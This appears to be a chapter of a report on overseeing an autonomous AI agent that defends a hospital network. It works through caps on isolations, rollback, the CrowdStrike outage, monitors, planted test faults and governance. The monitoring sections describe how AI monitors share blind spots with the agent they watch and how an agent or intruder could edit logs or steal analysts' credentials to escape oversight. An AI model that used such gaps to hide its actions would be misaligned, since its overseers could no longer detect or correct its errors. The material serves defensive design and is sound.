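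Kang and colleagues describe their evaluation as analytic. They worked through two invented scenarios, and the passes and failures follow from the assumptions in each. They have no data from a working security centre, and their thresholds are defaults that operators can change. A hospital can use the framework as a list of things to specify and test, but there is no evidence yet that using it reduces outages.

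### Caps, rollback and automatic halts

The other SecODD scenario shows why an agent needs a cap even on actions that staff can reverse. After maintenance, the clocks on different machines are out of sync, so one-time login codes start to fail. The agent mistakes the failures for an attack and cancels credentials across the organisation. Staff can restore one account quickly but not thousands at once, and they may have lost their own credentials too. Kang and colleagues would remove this power from the agent and have it use narrower measures, such as limiting the login rate or blocking particular sources.

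A cap limits how many machines the agent may isolate in a given period. Let c be the cap, D the time before staff or software start to reconnect the machines, and r the time each one takes. If the agent uses the whole cap at once and the machines come back one after another, the longest outage is

D + c × r

Suppose the hospital lets its agent isolate at most 20 vital machines in any hour, and a guard halts the agent when it reaches this limit. Unless a person has confirmed an attack, a script starts reconnecting the machines and returning them to their safe states after 40 minutes, at a rate of one a minute. In the worst case, the agent wrongly isolates all 20 within 40 seconds. The last machine is then back after 40 + 20 × 1 = 60 minutes, the longest the wards can manage without the drug-order server. The hospital loses about 17 machine-hours.

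Without the cap, the agent could isolate 1,200 machines in those 40 minutes, at two seconds each. Reconnecting them at one a minute would take 20 hours.

The cap depends heavily on the rollback time, and has to fall from 20 machines to six if a rehearsal shows that each machine takes three minutes to reconnect. It also depends on software, rather than an analyst, starting the rollback. Even when an analyst is free, about one response in 44 takes longer than 49 minutes, which would leave time to reconnect only 11 machines. At six alerts an hour, 19% of responses take longer than 60 minutes, so no cap would be low enough.

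A cap limits how many machines can be isolated, regardless of their importance. Isolating twenty machines across the hospital may be manageable, but isolating the same number in intensive care could be deadly. The hospital therefore needs a lower cap for each ward, as well as the ban on isolating a server and its backup together.

The cap also limits the agent during a real attack. A program that doubles the number of infected machines every five minutes would pass 20 in about 22 minutes, and the agent would then have to stop. The hospital needs a cruder measure ready, such as a playbook that blocks traffic between departments but lets each ward keep working.

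Nuclear plants use a similar sequence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that keeps it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system assured to the highest standard. The limitation system makes expensive emergency shutdowns less frequent. Engineers still cannot assume the layers will fail independently. At the hospital, the agent would do the daily work, the caps would limit its mistakes, and the block between departments would be the last resort.

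The hospital can start with a low cap and raise it later. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes expanding an agent's autonomy only when each safety requirement has a measurable signal, a preset response and a named person responsible for problems. For example, the hospital could count the isolations that staff reverse each week and automatically halve the cap if the count exceeds two.

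### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Automated defence can cause a mass outage without making any decision about an attack. The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 came from a faulty update. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows devices, but the outage still disrupted hospitals and airlines.

CrowdStrike regularly sends its customers new detection rules so that its software can recognise the latest attacks. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule introduced in February 2024. That type's definition had 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. The mistake did no harm at first because every test and every early rule accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read the missing value.

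On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value in that field. The software tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list and crashed Windows. Because the software starts early when a computer boots, many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

Several checks could have prevented this. CrowdStrike had a program that validated new rules before release, but it was also written to expect 21 values, so it approved the faulty rule. All 12 automated test cases the company had chosen for this type of rule accepted anything in the last field. The software also lacked a bounds check, a short instruction that stops a program from reading past the end of a list.

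CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* explains that the company trusted its earlier tests, the validation program and the success of four such rules released in March and April. None of those rules used the 21st field, so their success did not show what would happen when a rule did.

A staged release would have reduced the damage most. A small group of machines would have received the update first, and others would have followed only if those machines kept working. The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post mortem suggests testing lessons learned* reports that CrowdStrike already staged releases of new software versions, but not of its rapid detection rules. If 1% of the affected computers had received the rule first, and the company had stopped when they went offline, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The crashes came soon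 after the update, so even a short wait would have revealed the problem.

A bounds check would have prevented the crash. It is a good example of a guard because it works whatever the rule is for. A cap on isolations would not have helped, because the software did not isolate anything. The hospital therefore needs separate limits on what its agent does and on how quickly anyone can change the agent.

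The outage also shows how a rollback can fail when the broken machines cannot receive the correction. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of its Windows sensors online was above 97% of the previous week's level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the outage began. A hospital that plans to reconnect isolated machines by script has to make sure the script can still reach them, for example through a management link that the agent cannot cut.

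CrowdStrike has since added the bounds check, corrected the number of values and widened its tests. It now releases detection rules in stages, with a waiting period after each, and gives customers more control over when they receive them. The faulty rule did not affect computers running Linux or macOS, so a hospital could have kept its backup drug-order server running if the server used one of those systems.

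Staging delays protection for machines in the later groups, and CrowdStrike had designed the rapid rules to keep up with attackers. The hospital could shorten the wait for an urgent update, but should still try it first on perhaps 50 of its 5,000 machines. If it chose machines that patients do not depend on, the wards could continue to work even if all 50 crashed.

### Limits that an attacker can learn

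One objection to authority limits is that they reveal to attackers what the defender will not do. An intruder who learns that the agent never isolates bedside monitors will try to hide on one. Knowing about the cap, an intruder can use it up with 20 decoys before starting the real attack.

Keeping the limits secret helps only for a while. An intruder can trigger alerts on different machines and see which ones stay connected, or steal the agent's configuration. Cryptographers have long assumed that an enemy will learn how a cipher works, and they design it so that only the key has to stay secret. The hospital should likewise choose limits that remain safe when an intruder knows them. Keeping the exact figures private, or varying the cap at random between 15 and 20, can still make an attack harder to plan.

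A limit on the agent does not have to leave the machine undefended. Bedside monitors, for example, are still protected by restricted connections. An intruder also gains much less by using up the cap if reaching it triggers the block between departments. The intruder can still cause disruption this way, so the wards must be able to work safely while the block is in place.

Under SecODD, the agent's limits can change with the evidence, so strong signs of ransomware could allow it to isolate a machine that is normally off limits. But an intruder may forge those signs to make the agent disconnect a vital server, and Kang and colleagues warn that attackers may target the logs and guards themselves. Evidence that gives the agent extra authority should therefore come from a source that an intruder on the network cannot change, and the most dangerous actions should keep a hard limit.

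The objection is strongest where the hospital has no substitute for the forbidden action. An old laboratory analyser may need to exchange data with dozens of machines, and isolating it may stop urgent blood tests. If the agent may not isolate it, an intruder there has an advantage. Suppose this limit prevents four harmful isolations a year but allows one extra successful attack every 20 years, or 0.05 a year. The limit is worth keeping if an attack does less than 80 times as much harm as one of those isolations. An intruder who knows about the limit will attack the analyser more often, so the hospital should assume a higher attack rate than the one in its past records.

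## How to design the monitoring

The hospital based its limits on estimates of how often the agent is wrong, how long a rollback takes and how long a ward can work without a server. Any of these can change once the agent is in service, so someone has to keep measuring them. A monitor is a person or program that watches the automation and reports signs of failure but, unlike a guard, does not block anything itself.

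### Programs, people and auditors

Some failures are over in seconds and others develop over months, so the hospital needs monitors that work at different speeds:

| | Programs | Analysts | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timescale | Milliseconds to seconds | Minutes to hours | Weeks to months |
| What they measure | Whether each action is within the authority limits and had the intended effect, and whether logs still arrive | Isolations on each ward, reversals, and the time left before an outage becomes dangerous | Error rates, catch rates, rollback times and changes to the network |
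| What triggers a response | A forbidden action, an unexpected result or a missing log | An unusual count, or any action on a vital machine | A measurement that no longer supports the safety case |
| Response | A guard blocks the action, or the program alerts an analyst | The analyst reverses the action or narrows the agent's authority | The auditor requires new tests or a revised safety case |

Suppose the agent isolates the imaging server at three in the morning. Within a second, a program confirms that the agent is allowed to isolate this server and checks the network switch to see whether the connection is down. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, recommend checking the observed state instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. An analyst then reconnects the server after seeing that a technician is moving scans. Six weeks later, an auditor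 finds that this was the third such mistake, and that the safety case relied on the calendar of planned changes to list every transfer. The auditor can use these findings to prevent another outage.

### The false-alarm problem

Suppose the agent takes 100,000 actions a year, from blocking a web address to isolating a server, and 100 of them are wrong. A monitoring program catches 90% of the wrong actions but also flags 2% of the right ones. The number of alarms it raises in a year is

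0.9 × 100 + 0.02 × 99,900 ≈ 2,090

Only 90 of these alarms, or about 4%, are real. Catching more of the errors would hardly change this, because even if the program caught all 100, less than 5% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the share of correct actions that the program wrongly flags would have to fall from 2% to 0.09%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects intruders. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the accuracy of the detector while ignoring how rare real events are. If I is an intrusion and A an alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is

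P(I | A) = P(I) P(A | I) / [P(I) P(A | I) + P(not I) P(A | not I)]

Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million are affected. If a detector flags all 20 but also wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless records, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are real.

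He expected staff to learn to ignore such alarms even if they had time to investigate them all. The hospital does have time, since investigating 2,090 alarms a year at 15 minutes each takes less than an hour and a half a day. But an analyst who finds nothing wrong 22 times out of 23 may stop looking carefully.

Axelsson assumed his figures. He found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he relied on research in industrial plants. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, considers the problem still unsolved. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite measurements from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or between two and 13 a day, were real attacks.

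### Choosing the threshold

A monitoring program can estimate the chance p that an action is wrong and raise an alarm when p passes a threshold. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, and M the harm that a check prevents when the action really is wrong. An alarm is worth raising if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

p > F / (F + M)

A false alarm takes 15 minutes of an analyst's time. If wrongly isolating an office computer wastes two hours of a clerk's time, the threshold for that computer is 0.25 / 2.25, or about 11%. If the hospital considers a wrongful isolation of the drug-order server as bad as 500 lost hours, the threshold for that server is 0.05%. This is below the agent's average error rate of 0.1%, so an analyst should check every isolation of that server, whether or not the program flags it. If the agent isolates vital machines 500 times a year, checking all of those isolations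 takes 125 hours.

M includes only harm that an analyst can still prevent, so it is zero if the damage is complete before anyone looks. F also grows with the number of alarms, because each one delays the response to the others and makes analysts less attentive.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of how to detect malicious commands, instead recommends accepting more false alarms and having analysts sift through them, because a lower false-alarm rate may mean missing real attacks. This is good advice for the drug-order server, but applying it to all 100,000 actions is riskier because analysts would have to stay careful when nearly every alarm is false.

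*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* weighs the cost of acting on every signal against the fact that a detector is useless if staff ignore it. It proposes rules for how long to wait before responding. Waiting may bring more evidence, but it leaves less time to respond.

### Exclusions that stay in place

Staff often deal with false alarms by adding an exclusion, which tells a detection rule to ignore certain circumstances. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Its maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in place after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection for an attack technique.

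Attackers can exploit many of these exclusions. Of those based on a file's name or location, 64.1% would apply to any program with a matching filename, even one run by a user with no special rights. If the hospital's analysts exclude everything called "backup.exe", an intruder can get a malicious program excluded by giving it that name. Excluding a program in a protected folder is safer because the intruder first needs permission to write there.

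The study covers public rules, which organisations may adapt, and does not show how often attackers use the exclusions. Many of the exclusions may still be justified. The hospital could give each exclusion an owner and an expiry date, and start its reviews with broad exclusions that an ordinary user could exploit.

### Monitors that miss the same errors

If two monitors each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. Suppose instead that half of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, such as missing logs. That cause makes both monitors miss 5% of errors. Each misses another 5% for its own reasons, so the share that both miss is

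0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)² ≈ 5.3%

More than five times as many errors now get past both monitors. Shared causes can also produce false alarms. The next table shows both cases for the agent's 100,000 actions, assuming each monitor flags 2% of correct actions. In the last column, half of each monitor's misses and half of its false alarms have a shared cause.

| When the hospital raises an alarm | Independent monitors | Monitors with shared causes |
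|---|---|---|
| Either monitor flags the action | 99 errors caught, 3,956 false alarms | 95 errors caught, 2,987 false alarms |
| Both monitors flag the action | 81 errors caught, 40 false alarms | 85 errors caught, 1,009 false alarms |

Requiring both monitors to agree works well against false alarms only if the monitors are independent. In that case, 67% of alarms are real, compared with 8% when the monitors' false alarms have shared causes.

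Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, examines this problem in AI systems that write, defend and test software. Let b be the chance that the agent makes an error in a given situation, and t the chance that the monitor misses that error. The chance of an unnoticed error is

P = E[b] E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average over all situations. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the situations that mislead the agent also tend to mislead the monitor.

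For example, suppose some logs are missing in 10% of situations. The agent errs in 0.55% of its actions when logs are missing and 0.05% otherwise, which averages 0.1%. The monitor misses 55% of errors when logs are missing and 5% otherwise, which averages 10%. If the two rates were unrelated, about ten of the agent's 100 errors a year would go unnoticed. Instead, about 33 do, because the agent makes more than half its errors when logs are missing, and the monitor is most likely to miss errors then.

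Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio, ρ, which is the monitor's miss rate on the agent's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors that engineers plant independently. Here ρ is 32.5% divided by 10%, or about 3.3. A value of 1 would mean that the monitor and the agent fail independently.

A monitor built on the same model as the agent may have a high ρ, because their shared training would lead both to classify the same actions as normal. Buying the monitor from another company helps less than it seems, since companies train their models on overlapping public data and may start from the same base model. Ghanem cites two 2026 experiments with AI-written programs. In one, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, voting among five gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Neither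 experiment tested network defenders, and Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has measured shared failures across building, defending and testing.

A simple program that counts isolated machines does not depend on how any model classifies normal behaviour, but it finds only the kind of error it was written to find. The hospital could pair it with a monitor that uses a different model and takes its data from network switches instead of the logs the agent reads.

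### Reviewers who share the agent's assumptions

A human reviewer seems more independent than a second model, but can lose that independence by reading the agent's conclusion first. Carlucci and colleagues describe how an AI agent's explanation reaches the reviewer together with the work, so the reviewer tends to confirm what the agent intended, even when they are careful and have plenty of time.

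Reviewers can also gradually adopt the agent's assumptions. If the agent has closed every alert about overnight transfers for a year, new reviewers may conclude from its records that such transfers are harmless. An intruder who copies patient data at night would then get past both the agent and the reviewers.

Ghanem proposes having reviewers judge before they see the machine's answer, and measuring ρ for people as well as programs. He predicts that ρ will be higher when reviewers see the answer first, but nobody has tested this directly. The hospital could do so by showing the agent's conclusion to half its analysts at the start and to the other half only after they have decided.

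### Reviewing a sample

Reviewing every action leaves very little time for each. At 15 seconds an action, reviewing 100,000 actions a year takes about 417 hours. In the same time, analysts could spend 15 minutes on each of 1,667 alarms from the monitoring program. These alarms would include about 72 real errors, and analysts who judge 80% of them correctly would find about 57. Reviewing every action would find more errors only if analysts caught more than 57% of them at 15 seconds an action.

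Ghanem similarly hypothesises that, when there are many actions, reviewing selected actions catches more errors than approving each one. This does not apply to irreversible actions, which still need approval before they are taken.

Analysts who review only alarms learn nothing about the errors that the program misses, so the hospital should also review a random sample of unflagged actions. An intruder may learn which actions the program flags, but cannot predict which unflagged actions analysts will review. However, a small sample can miss rare errors. If analysts review 1,000 unflagged actions and find no errors, the error rate could still be up to 0.3% by the 3/n rule, or almost 300 unnoticed errors a year.

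### Planted test faults

The hospital can measure how many errors its analysts catch by planting some itself. In *One Year Later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace this idea to earlier proposals for testing radar operators and factory inspectors. Airports now use it widely. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a stored image of a weapon to the picture of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns at once whether the suspicious object was a test.

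*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. Decisions that affect an individual screener, such as sending them for retraining, need higher reliability and therefore more tests.

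The researchers compared these scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did well on planted images also did better in the covert tests. But screeners found 79% of the real items, which was lower than their average score on planted images. The hospital should likewise expect planted faults to overstate how many real errors its analysts catch.

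Some planted images look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 600 images to 83 professional screeners. In about one image in six, the weapon lined up unnaturally with the other objects, which made it easier to find. They estimated that without this flaw, screeners at the airport would miss 12.8% of planted weapons instead of 11.7%, so the effect is small.

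Tests can also become too easy. In Buser and colleagues' study, scores rose over the four years. The number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 roughly doubled, from 93 to 189, probably because more screeners came close to the maximum score and were harder to tell apart. The screeners may have become more skilled or recognised the images. The researchers advise replacing the easiest images when average scores approach 90%.

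At the hospital, engineers could add two false records a week to the list of the agent's actions, such as an isolation that the evidence does not justify. If analysts caught 80 of the 100 planted in a year, their true detection rate would probably be between 72% and 88%. Engineers should also mark some sound actions for special review, because otherwise analysts could score well by rejecting everything. A few times a year, engineers should have the agent actually take a wrong action, such as isolating a spare server without cause, to test whether analysts can reverse the action as well as notice it.

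Planted faults also reveal when attention drops. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation-security research centre, describes a study in which busy screeners began to miss more planted items after ten minutes, and their performance then fell faster and faster. The European Union limits screeners to 20 minutes of image inspection at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. The hospital could use the results from its own planted faults to decide how often analysts should switch tasks.

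### What the analyst's screen should show

An analyst reviewing an isolation needs to know how much time is left, what the agent is still allowed to do and how uncertain its decision was. When the agent isolates the drug-order server, the screen might show that:

- the server has been offline for 12 minutes, and an analyst must start reconnecting it within 38 minutes
- the agent has used seven of the 20 isolations it may make this hour
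- two of the 12 directory servers have stopped sending logs
- 70% of the agent's past decisions with this level of confidence were correct

The last figure should come from reviewed decisions, because a model's 95% confidence score may not match its actual accuracy. The screen should also clearly mark the missing logs so that nobody mistakes them for a quiet network.

### Attacks on the monitoring

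*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) argues that human oversight gives attackers a new target. It checks a general oversight system against STRIDE, a standard list of security threats that includes false identities, altered data and denial of service. The analysis identifies possible attacks but does not measure how common they are.

An intruder who steals an analyst's password can reverse the agent's correct actions, and the records will show the analyst's name. Ditz and colleagues warn that an AI agent could also find and use such credentials. The hospital can issue physical security keys, keep staff credentials off any machine the agent can reach, and require two people to widen the agent's authority, which also makes bribery and threats less effective.

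An intruder may send false signals that make an infected server look healthy. Digital signatures can show that nobody changed a message on its way to the analyst, but not that the message was accurate when it was sent. Analysts therefore need a second source that the intruder is unlikely to control, such as a network switch's traffic records or, in a hospital, a phone call to the ward.

A flood of alerts can hide an attack by lengthening the queue. The hospital can combine alerts with the same cause, treat a sudden surge as a possible attack, and give vital machines a separate queue with its own analyst. Sixteen decoys on office computers then wouldn't delay an alert about the drug-order server. Ditz and colleagues point out that an attacker can also flood the overseers' network, which would stop analysts at a remote site from intervening. Those analysts need a second connection that shares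 no equipment with the first.

An agent or intruder that can edit the logs can hide what it did. To prevent this, the hospital can send each entry immediately to a separate machine that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change old ones. It can also link the entries with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from data and that changes if the data change:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

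Each new hash depends on the previous one, so altering an old entry makes every later hash wrong. An intruder with full control of the log machine could recalculate them all, so the hospital should regularly copy the latest hash to a place the intruder cannot reach. This reveals changes to old entries, but not whether an entry was true when the agent wrote it. It also misses events that nobody logged, so every machine should send a short message at fixed intervals, and a program should raise an alarm when one is missing.

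The tests also need protection. An intruder who can edit the list of planted faults could mark a real attack as a test. Ghanem adds that attackers who learn the test cases can prepare for them, so engineers should keep the cases secret and change them regularly. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing only summary figures on monitoring and giving auditors the full data in confidence.

### When to suspend the agent or reopen the safety case

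Before the agent goes into service, the hospital should decide which measurements will reduce its authority and which will reopen the safety case. These thresholds are illustrative:

| Indicator | Threshold | Effect on the agent | Effect on the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in inputs | More than 5% of a day's alerts fall outside the conditions in the tests | It may only advise on those alerts | Engineers test it on the new conditions |
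| Rising reversals | Staff reverse six or more actions in a week | The cap on isolations falls by half | Auditors estimate the error rate again |
| Failed rollback drill | Reconnecting a machine takes longer than planned | The cap falls to match the new time, or to zero if rollback fails | Engineers recalculate the longest outage |
| Missed test faults | Analysts catch fewer than 70% | It may take only actions that do not rely on their review | The hospital reduces the safety credit for analysts |
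| New model | Any update to the agent or its monitor | It starts again with a low cap | Engineers measure errors and ρ again |
| Altered logs | Any incorrect hash | Playbooks replace it | Auditors check all evidence from those logs |

Indicators can raise false alarms too. Suppose staff normally reverse two actions a week and the reversals occur at random. A threshold of six reversals a week would trigger by chance a little less than once a year. If the agent's error rate tripled and staff reversed six actions a week on average, the threshold would trigger in about 55% of weeks, so the hospital would usually notice within two weeks. A threshold of four would reveal the change sooner but would trigger by chance about seven times a year.

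A fall in reversals may mean that the agent has improved or that analysts have stopped checking it. Planted faults can help distinguish the two. If analysts still catch 80% of them, the agent has probably improved. Ghanem applies a similar test to individual reviewers, arguing that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not really reviewing it.

Drift in inputs matters because the agent's tests cover only certain conditions. SCSC guidance includes the objective that a system should tolerate inputs unlike those in its training. An attacker can also cause drift deliberately. Axelsson noted that software that learns what is normal can learn to accept an intruder's activity. If an intruder increases the nightly flow of data by 1% a day, no single day looks unusual, but the flow doubles in about ten weeks. The hospital should compare current activity with both last week's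 activity and a fixed record from a period it has checked.

Safeguards can also weaken without any one measurement crossing its threshold. Carlucci and colleagues describe how staff may grant more exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never found anything, and let the workload grow without adding reviewers. Each decision may be reasonable, but pressure to save time biases them all towards weaker oversight. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors track the number and age of exceptions and compare the agent's volume of work with its reviewers' capacity. At the hospital, auditors could reopen the safety case if several of these figures worsened for three months in a row, even if all were still within their limits.

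## What people still decide, and who is accountable

A program can halve the agent's cap when staff reverse six actions in a week, but people have to choose the cap, the threshold and the machines the agent may touch. They can take days or weeks over these choices, so even a fast attack doesn't prevent people from making them. Gaube and colleagues describe three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects individual outputs. In systemic oversight, people change the system or the organisation around it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. They warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several AI models interact. The hospital could still use the two slower kinds to oversee such a system.

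### Decisions that can wait for a person

As with safe states, security staff cannot set the authority limits alone. A small group that includes network engineers and ward managers can ask, for each machine, what would happen if the agent wrongly isolated it at the worst time of day. The group then recommends limits to an executive, who signs them.

Slankamenac told IT-Online that a model cannot be the final authority on its own permissions. A written instruction not to disable privileged accounts will probably work, but if the rule matters, the agent should need approval to disable one. The group that approves the agent's limits can lose track of what it approved as the vendor updates the agent. Twice a year, engineers could describe ten staged incidents, ask each member to predict what the agent will do, and then run them. Members who get four wrong do not understand the agent well enough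 to approve its limits.

The hospital's leaders have to decide how much disruption they will accept to stop attacks. In the earlier comparison, the agent was better than playbooks only if a successful attack did more than 40 times as much harm as a wrongful isolation. Security staff can calculate that threshold, but the medical director is better placed to judge whether the real ratio is above or below it, because that depends on missed doses and cancelled operations. That judgement will be a guess unless wards practise working without their systems. A ward that works from printed drug sheets for an hour every few months can report what goes wrong, including problems that take most of the hour to appear.

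Irreversible actions usually come after containment, when there is time to think. Suppose engineers want to restore the records server at two in the afternoon from a copy made at midnight, which would erase 14 hours of test results. If the agent has already cut off the intruder, a recovery manager and a senior doctor can find out whether the laboratory still has those results before deciding. Both should have to agree to the restore, and they should practise such decisions in advance with incomplete information.

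A hospital that uses an automated agent to defend its network should classify the agent's actions by whether anyone can undo their consequences, such as a missed dose. Waiting for approval can also cause irreversible harm. If an intruder is copying patient records, nobody can get the copied records back, so the agent should be free to cut that connection without asking.

Recovery also leaves time for human judgement. An incident commander still has to choose whether drug orders or laboratory results come back first, and whether to trust a backup made while the intruder was present. Software can restore a laptop from a clean copy, so Steve Durbin, who heads the Information Security Forum, a membership association, is too sweeping when he argues in SecurityWeek's *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense* that systems stay down until people fix them. Durbin recommends exercises in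 which the tools are wrong, slow or compromised. In one such exercise, engineers could hide a harmless test file in a backup to stand for malware, and the agent could then report that the backup is clean.

People must also be able to withdraw the agent's authority. An analyst on shift should be able to narrow it immediately, without asking permission. Restoring it should require two people and evidence that the problem has gone. Playbooks should take over in the meantime, since an intruder may have provoked the withdrawal.

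This power is of little use if the hospital cannot manage without the agent. With the agent off, the two analysts could clear only about a fifth of the incoming alerts, so managers might keep a faulty agent running. Slankamenac does not see agents as a way to shrink teams, because only experienced staff can properly review an agent's work. If the agent only gave advice for one shift each quarter, analysts would get some practice and the hospital would learn how much outside help it would need.

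### The dispute over approval

IT Brew reports that security chiefs disagreed about human approval at the RSAC security conference in March 2026. The Google Cloud and PayPal executives mentioned earlier, who both spoke there, consider people too slow for at least some defences. Google Cloud, unlike PayPal, sells security products, so its executive has a commercial reason to say this. Emma Smith, Vodafone's global security chief, was more concerned about scale. She said that her field relies more on technical controls it can prove over time than on controls that depend on human behaviour, and that a human in the loop is not a long-term solution.

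David Boda, chief security and resilience officer at Nationwide Building Society, a British lender, would not let an agent lead his defence today, but he sees it as his job to make that possible because he expects organised criminals to use the technology. Erez Yalon of Checkmarx, a vendor of software-security tools, thinks many organisations' security is too immature for them to remove people. Durbin wants human approval by default for any AI that can act on systems or data, but he accepts automated containment in the first seconds of an attack, with a handover to people when confidence drops or the stakes rise.

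Slankamenac takes a middle position, though he leads his firm's AI practice and so should count as a vendor too. He would let an agent gather evidence or isolate one computer with little or no approval. The agent would have less authority over actions that are harder to reverse, affect more of the network or change who has access to what. Some actions would need explicit approval, and others would be forbidden.

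The two sides may partly be thinking of different actions. The earlier test for intervening during an attack can be adapted to approval, with d now the share of wrong proposals that the approver rejects. If the approver never rejects a correct action, the only cost is L, the average extra harm while a correct action waits, and approval reduces harm on average when

e × d × A > (1 − e) × L

Suppose 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong and approvers reject half of those. If wrongly isolating an office laptop loses two hours of work, approval saves an average of 0.02 hours per request. If one wait in 1,000 lets malware spread and loses 100 hours, the average loss from waiting, L, is 0.1 hours per request, about five times what approval saves. If the agent instead proposes to wipe a server, where a mistake loses 5,000 hours, approval saves an average of 50 hours per request, while waiting loses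 about ten.

The dispute therefore depends on how often agents are wrong, how many mistakes approvers catch, how much harm remains after staff reverse a mistake, and how often a delay lets an attack spread. Researchers could measure these for each kind of action, but IT Brew quotes no figures on them from either side. The evidence on automation bias suggests that routine approval catches fewer errors than its supporters hope, while the average breakout time of 29 minutes suggests that people are fast enough to respond to some attacks.

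Randall Degges of Snyk, another security vendor, proposes that a company log every decision the AI makes, have a person review whether they would have made the same one, and become more willing to remove people as agreement approaches 100%. This agreement score has the same weakness as overall agreement in shadow running, so the company would need a separate score for vital machines.

### The governance latency gap

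Yazdinejad and colleagues describe a "governance latency gap", which arises when safe operation requires action faster than human judgement, authorisation or accountability processes allow. The gap extends beyond the time available to respond, because rules and investigations also depend on a person having been present. Existing frameworks rest on four assumptions: an identifiable person makes the decision, staff notify others before a serious step, someone can explain the decision as it happens, and its effects stay within one jurisdiction. A defensive agent that cuts a link to another country in milliseconds can break all four.

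Yazdinejad and colleagues propose four principles:

| Principle | Main controls | Possible use at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Policy rules constrain autonomous action | Permitted actions, forbidden assets, time limits and safe failure states | The agent may isolate a workstation for 40 minutes, but never a bedside monitor |
| The system escalates when it passes a threshold | A request to a person, or a switch to reduced authority | The agent asks before blocking another hospital's traffic |
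| Third parties can audit decisions | Protected logs that link each event to an action and a model version | An outside investigator can reconstruct an isolation |
| Responses follow cross-border practices | Notices to neighbours, shared terms and agreed channels | A foreign laboratory learns at once that the agent has cut its connection |

Their escalation rule applies if any one of four conditions is true:

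t > T, or C < τ_C, or R > τ_R, or X > τ_X

Here t is the time elapsed, C the agent's confidence, R the estimated risk and X the effect on outside organisations. The other symbols are the limits. During a one-minute attack, asking a person is useless, so only the switch to reduced authority can help. Having four triggers also increases false escalations. If each fires wrongly on 2% of actions, independently of the others, about 7.8% of actions set off at least one. At 100,000 actions a year, that is about 21 unnecessary escalations a day. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose measuring false and missed escalations, but their power-grid scenario is stylised and provides no results.

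Under their framework, people exercise authority when they design the system rather than when it acts. Hospitals already accept a similar arrangement. A nurse can give adrenaline to a patient with a severe allergic reaction without waiting for a doctor, because doctors have agreed the protocol in advance. The doctors still control the treatment in a useful sense, since the protocol specifies the condition, the drug and the dose.

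Approving a playbook is much like approving that protocol. Approving an agent is different, because the approvers do not know what it will choose. The hospital's 5,000 machines form about 12.5 million pairs, and no committee can consider the effect of losing each pair. The committee can forbid the agent from isolating both machines in any pair known to be dangerous to lose, and can cap the number of vital machines it isolates at, say, 20 an hour. Within those limits, the agent chooses which machines to isolate.

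The approvers also need to learn about mistakes soon enough to change the limits. At 500 decisions a year, a bad limit affects about 125 decisions if they review it every three months, but only about ten if a weekly count of reversals alerts them. Approval in advance is a form of human control if something outside the agent enforces the limits, the approvers can roughly predict the agent's behaviour, and they can correct a bad limit quickly. They then control the policy and the size of the worst mistake, but not individual actions. A safety case can claim credit for limits that work, but no extra credit because someone signed them.

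### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the law's text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, monitor it for faults, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to stop it in a safe state. A stop button on a defensive agent is therefore not enough unless something, such as a playbook, keeps the network safe afterwards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists other requirements that apply alongside Article 14, such as risk management, record keeping and accuracy.

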